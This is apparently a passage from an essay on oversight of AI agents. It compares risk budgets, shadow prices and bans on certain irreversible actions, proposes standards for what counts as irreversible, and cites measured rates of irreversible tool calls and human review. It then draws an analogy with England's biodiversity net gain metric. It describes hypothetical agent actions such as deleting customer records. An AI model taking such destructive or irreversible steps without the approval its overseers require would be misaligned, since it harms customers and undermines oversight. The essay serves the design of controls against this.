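Under a separate budget for risk, as under lexical priority, no saving in money or machine-hours can raise the amount of risk the agent is allowed. But the Safety First axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues would make the agent always take the safest option. With a budget, an agent that has 1% available may choose an option with a 0.9% chance of disaster over one with a 0.1% chance, even if doing so saves only a dollar.

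Some absolutists accept a similar structure. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) models them as first filtering out acts whose expected "duty value" is too low, then choosing the remaining act with the highest expected value. Like other separate budgets, such a limit has a shadow price whenever it rules out an act the agent would otherwise choose. A company that refuses to raise its limit on the chance of a disaster from 1% to 2% for another $5,000 of work treats the disaster as if it cost at least $5,000 / 0.01 = $500,000.

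Overseers can restore part of the priority by requiring the agent to choose the safer of two options that are about equally useful. They can also forbid actions that are certain to cause a serious permanent loss, such as deleting the only copy of customer records, and use the budget only for uncertain losses. The second rule would block the original deletion no matter how much of the 1% remained.

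### Irreversible for whom, how soon and at what cost?

A budget for the chance of disaster counts every disaster the same, so overseers must decide which losses qualify as disasters. Under Chen's definition, a loss can be irreversible even if later actions recover most of it. By that standard, four wasted machine-hours are irreversible, since nobody can get them back. A useful definition therefore needs a minimum size of loss, as well as limits on time and cost.

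It also has to name who does the undoing. The table applies three invented standards to the same actions.

| Action | Can the agent undo it alone within an hour? | Can the company undo it within a week for under $10,000? | Can the affected person be put back where they were? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete records that have an off-site backup | no | yes | yes, if nobody needed them that week |
| Email one customer's address to another | no | no | no |
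| Cancel a customer's insurance by mistake | yes | yes | no, if the customer had an accident meanwhile |
| Delete duplicate log files | no | no | nobody is affected |

The first standard would block the routine deletion of duplicate logs. The second would treat the cancelled insurance as reversible because the company can reinstate the policy, even though the customer may have lost a house in the meantime. For a budget meant to prevent serious harm, the best standard combines the last two columns and counts a loss if it is above a stated size and the company cannot make the affected people whole within the limits.

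Irreversible actions appear to be uncommon in current use. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify tool calls that agents made through its public API. Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible. The typical example was an email to a customer.

At that rate, a task of 200 actions would include 1.6 irreversible ones on average. If a person took two minutes to review each one, review would take about three minutes per task, so asking for approval every time looks practical. Some work would need far more reviews. For example, an agent that answers customers sends emails all day and can't take them back.

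But the 0.8% is not the chance of irreversible harm. Most emails to customers do no damage, while a deletion that looks reversible can be permanent if the backup is broken. The classification also relies on a model's reading of single actions, often without information about backups or approvals outside the conversation. Overseers can use the figure to estimate how many approvals to expect, but not to decide how much of the budget each action should use.

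### Habitat units and the habitats outside them

Planners in England already use a system that combines exchange rates, separate budgets and special treatment for irreplaceable things. Since 2024, most new developments have had to leave the habitats they affect worth at least 10% more than before, on the site or elsewhere. Developers measure this with the statutory biodiversity metric. For habitats measured by area, the formula is

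units = hectares × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Distinctiveness runs from 0 to 8 and depends on factors such as how rare the habitat type is. Condition runs from 1 for poor to 3 for good. Strategic significance can add as much as 15% for habitats in places that local plans identify as important for nature.

For example, two hectares of grassland with a distinctiveness of 4, in moderate condition (2) and outside any such area (1), are worth 2 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 16 units. A developer who builds over all of it has to provide 17.6 units.

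New habitat counts for less if it is difficult to create, far away or slow to mature. The discount for time is 3.5% a year, so the value of a habitat that takes ten years to mature is multiplied by 0.965¹⁰, or about 0.70. If the developer creates similar grassland nearby, with no discount for difficulty, and it reaches good condition in ten years, each hectare is worth 4 × 3 × 0.70 = 8.4 units. The developer needs about 2.1 hectares.

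The scores are grades that experts chose, so multiplying them has the same weakness as multiplying severity by occurrence. The metric limits the damage by restricting trades. Hedgerows and watercourses have their own units, based on length, and developers may not add these to area units or convert one type into another. Otherwise a developer could bury a stream and make up for it with a meadow, even though the stream's fish would lose their habitat. A site with all three types has to gain 10% in each. Even among area habitats, developers generally have to replace a highly distinctive habitat with the same type.

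Irreplaceable habitats, such as ancient woodland and blanket bog, stay outside the calculation. Developers record them, but no number of units can make up for losing them. One reason may be that the formula stops being a useful guide to compensation when a habitat takes centuries to develop. If the time discount continued for 400 years, the multiplier would be less than one in a million, and a developer would have to plant over a million hectares of new woodland for every hectare of old woodland lost.

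The government lists these habitats in regulations, so developers don't have to judge for themselves what is irreplaceable. A person at the planning authority must decide whether to allow the loss of a listed habitat, and may approve it for "wholly exceptional reasons" if the developer offers suitable compensation, which the authority assesses case by case.

In *Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain using evidence from early-adopter jurisdictions*, Zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2021) studied projects in councils that had adopted similar rules before biodiversity net gain became compulsory nationally. The area of non-urban habitat fell by 34%. To compensate, developers generally promised smaller but better habitats, due years later. About 95% of the promised units were on or next to the building sites, where the researchers found that authorities might be unable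 to enforce the promises. A budget of this kind can therefore balance even when habitat is lost immediately and its replacement is uncertain.

The units also don't capture some of the biodiversity they are meant to measure. *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* (Marshall et al., 2024) compared sites' scores with the species living there. Sites with higher scores had more diverse plants, but not more diverse birds or butterflies. A developer could therefore meet the 10% target without helping birds or butterflies.

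The metric was in force at the start of 2026, but the government had said in December 2025 that it would exempt developments smaller than 0.2 hectares, mainly to reduce the burden on small builders. A threshold for each site has the same weakness as a 1% limit for each action. Each exempt site can destroy only a little habitat, but nobody has to add up the losses across thousands of them, and a developer with slightly more than 0.2 hectares has a reason to divide the land.
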